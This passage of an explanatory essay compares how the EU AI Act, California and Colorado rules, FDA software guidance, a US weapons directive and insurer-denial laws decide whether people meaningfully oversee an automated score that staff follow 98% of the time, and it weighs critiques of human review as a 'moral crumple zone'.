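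Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must usually confirm a match separately. The article sets no target for the share of wrong outputs overseers should catch. The duty to keep them aware of automation bias is fairly weak, because Skitka's students made about as many errors even when researchers told them to verify the computer's directions.

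These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk systems built into products. Until 2 December 2027, the job score's supplier has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR but not with Article 14 of the AI Act.

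### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator considered a test based on how much a technology influences a human decision, then dropped it. Its first draft, in November 2024, covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, such as by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor, which would clearly have included the job score.

In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency replaced "facilitate" with "replace" in the definition. The agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it wanted to focus for now on the higher-risk case of no human involvement, simplify compliance for businesses, and move closer to the rules elsewhere. It says it may revisit the definition. The agency also removed a reference to evaluating whether human involvement is needed from the rules on risk assessments.

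Under the final wording, quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025), technology substantially replaces human decisions if a business uses its output "without human involvement". To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. They must tell people before using it, explain its logic on request, and in many cases let them opt out or appeal to a person.

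This test correctly puts the score outside the rules for the recruiter who reads the files, but not for the one who copies the score. But the regulator would need evidence of what each recruiter did, which the 98% figure doesn't provide. An employer could also easily try to avoid the rules by putting a recruiter's name on each decision.

Colorado's test looks more closely at whether a system actually influences a decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Adding a reviewer doesn't take a system outside the law. Both recruiters would probably be using covered technology, unless the careful one looked at the score only after deciding.

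The bill also defines meaningful human review unusually well. The reviewer must have training, enough information about the system, and the authority to override the decision. They must also consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". The recruiter who copies scores would not meet this standard. But people can request this review only after a decision has gone against them, and the employer has to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

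The law has some wide exclusions. One covers activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so the law might not apply to a program like Michigan's MiDAS, which wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. Another covers tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review of administrative processing, although a summary that leaves something out can influence a decision.

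The bill, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaces an earlier Colorado AI law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the law gives individuals no right to sue, so a rejected applicant would depend on the state's attorney general to enforce it.

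### Medical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet four criteria:

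- it doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces
- it displays or analyses medical information
- it supports a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software

The criteria concern what the software is intended for, so a risk score doesn't become a medical device just because doctors follow it in 98 cases out of 100.

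Urgency can affect where the line falls. The FDA doesn't intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA will oversee it as a device. The agency reasons that a doctor making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the advice, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. The Pentagon's *MIL-STD-882E* gives urgent displays a high rating for much the same reason.

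The first criterion depends on what the software analyzes, not on how much it influences the doctor. Software that grades a mammogram is a device even if radiologists pay little attention to it. Software that suggests a diagnosis from the radiologist's written findings can go unregulated, although a tired doctor could accept either output without checking.

The main change in 2026 concerns software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA treats a single specific output as a directive, so such software fails the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that some critics of the 2022 guidance said it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. The FDA has kept its interpretation but will no longer enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other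 criteria. Such software is still legally a device, and the agency could resume enforcement without a new law.

It makes sense not to require software to list bad alternatives when only one option is good. But if the software is wrong, the doctor sees only the wrong option and not the appropriate one.

### Weapons and industrial plants

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find, track and rank potential targets.

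So if an operator approves 98 of every 100 targets that a program scores highly, however briefly they look at each one, the weapon is still semi-autonomous. Software that only marks suspects, as officers describe Israel's Lavender, would be even further from the definition of an autonomous weapon because it fires nothing. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but semi-autonomous ones generally don't need this approval.

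The directive also requires that designs for both kinds of weapon allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Someone could use this requirement to object to a 20-second check, but it doesn't specify what levels are appropriate or require a person to approve each shot.

In December 2025 the cyber security agencies of the United States, Australia and several allies issued joint guidance to plant owners on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment. The guidance is not legally binding. It recommends that people remain responsible for safety, that owners restrict how AI systems connect to control equipment, and that plants be able to keep operating safely when the AI fails. It also advises against relying on large language models for safety decisions.

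The guidance works without a precise line between advice and decision. A dam owner would restrict the spillway program's access to the gate whether operators follow its figures 98% of the time or half the time. Similarly, the limits in the US market access rule for stockbrokers apply to an order whether a person or a program produced it.

### The same score under each test

This table assumes a score that staff follow in 98 cases out of 100, moved to whatever setting each rule covers.

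| Rule | Operative words | Is the score covered? | What follows if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | "draws strongly" | Probably, if an outside company produces it | A ban, with exceptions |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | "materially influencing" | Yes, because it profiles people | Duties on design and oversight |
| California | "without human involvement" | Only if the reviewer doesn't really review it | Notice, explanation, and often an opt-out or appeal |
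| Colorado | "materially influence" | Almost certainly | Notice, and human review after a bad outcome |
| FDA | "independently review the basis" | Depends on its inputs and urgency | Regulation as a medical device |
| Directive 3000.09 | "without further intervention by an operator" | Not as an autonomous weapon, if an operator selects each target | Approval by senior officials |

A developer can apply a test of formal role before selling a system, but an organisation can pass it by giving someone the power to say no, even if that person never uses it. A test of actual influence can identify a program that controls decisions in practice, but the result may change while the program stays the same. For example, recruiters may get busier and start copying scores they used to check, and the supplier may not find out.

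Regulators could use both a formal test before sale and a later check on how people use the system. Colorado's definition of review would be a good basis for that check if it applied to ordinary decisions as well as to appeals.

The laws also differ in which harms they cover. Article 22 applies to decisions about individuals, so it doesn't cover a program that opens a dam's gate, even though opening it could flood a town.

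### Rules that guard one direction

Some US states require a human decision only when a health insurer denies care. A California law in force since 2025 lets only a physician or another qualified health professional deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. An insurer's software may still approve care by itself. An Arizona law passed in 2025 requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials personally, using independent judgement.

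The asymmetry is reasonable because a wrong denial hurts a patient, who may not know how to appeal, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. It also leaves reviewers more time for each denial. Suppose software handles 1,000 requests and would deny 100. If each review takes four minutes, reviewing only the denials takes less than seven hours, while reviewing every request takes about 67.

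A one-way rule still depends on the quality of the review. Cigna's doctors already signed the rejections its software prepared, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, so a law that required only a signature would have changed nothing. Arizona requires independent judgement, which would be much harder to exercise at that speed.

The rule also has to guard against the more dangerous error. VioGén's one-way rule lets Spanish police raise a risk grade but not lower it. It doesn't make them check for grades that are too low, which is the error most likely to leave a woman without protection. A rule modelled on the insurance laws would require an officer to justify each low grade. At the dam, a one-way rule wouldn't be enough because neither direction is reliably safe.

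### Who benefits from a human reviewer?

Green objects to using human oversight to make algorithms acceptable. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting the algorithm's mistakes, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate program by pointing to the person who reviews it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

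This objection applies to California's final rules, because a business can avoid them by having a qualified person review each output, and it doesn't have to show that the person catches errors. The FDA's guidance comes a little closer to the evidence Green wants, since it says developers may sometimes need to test with users whether their software lets doctors review the basis for its advice.

In a 2019 article, "Moral Crumple Zones", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

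The aftermath of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe fits her description fairly well. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime but charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, although accident investigators had also blamed Uber's safety culture.

Defenders of human review reply that it has purposes beyond catching errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in "Humans in the Loop" (2023) that people in automated systems can have several roles, including giving reasons, treating those affected with dignity and taking responsibility. On this view, a rejected applicant can argue with a named reviewer, and it is harder for the organisation to claim that the computer decided and nobody is answerable.

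This reply is convincing for appeals, where the person affected can supply facts the program never had, as many people accused through MiDAS or Robodebt could have. It is less convincing for a reviewer who approves hundreds of outputs a day without hearing from anyone, because that reviewer can take the blame for an error but has little chance to prevent it.

Having a reviewer is also not enough if the reviewer can't explain the output. This is partly why the court in the SCHUFA case applied Article 22 to the agency that calculated the score.

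A law can let people appeal to a named reviewer and still hold the organisation, rather than the reviewer, liable if the system or the review fails. Stefany González Escarraman's family, for example, won their case against the Spanish state, not an individual officer.
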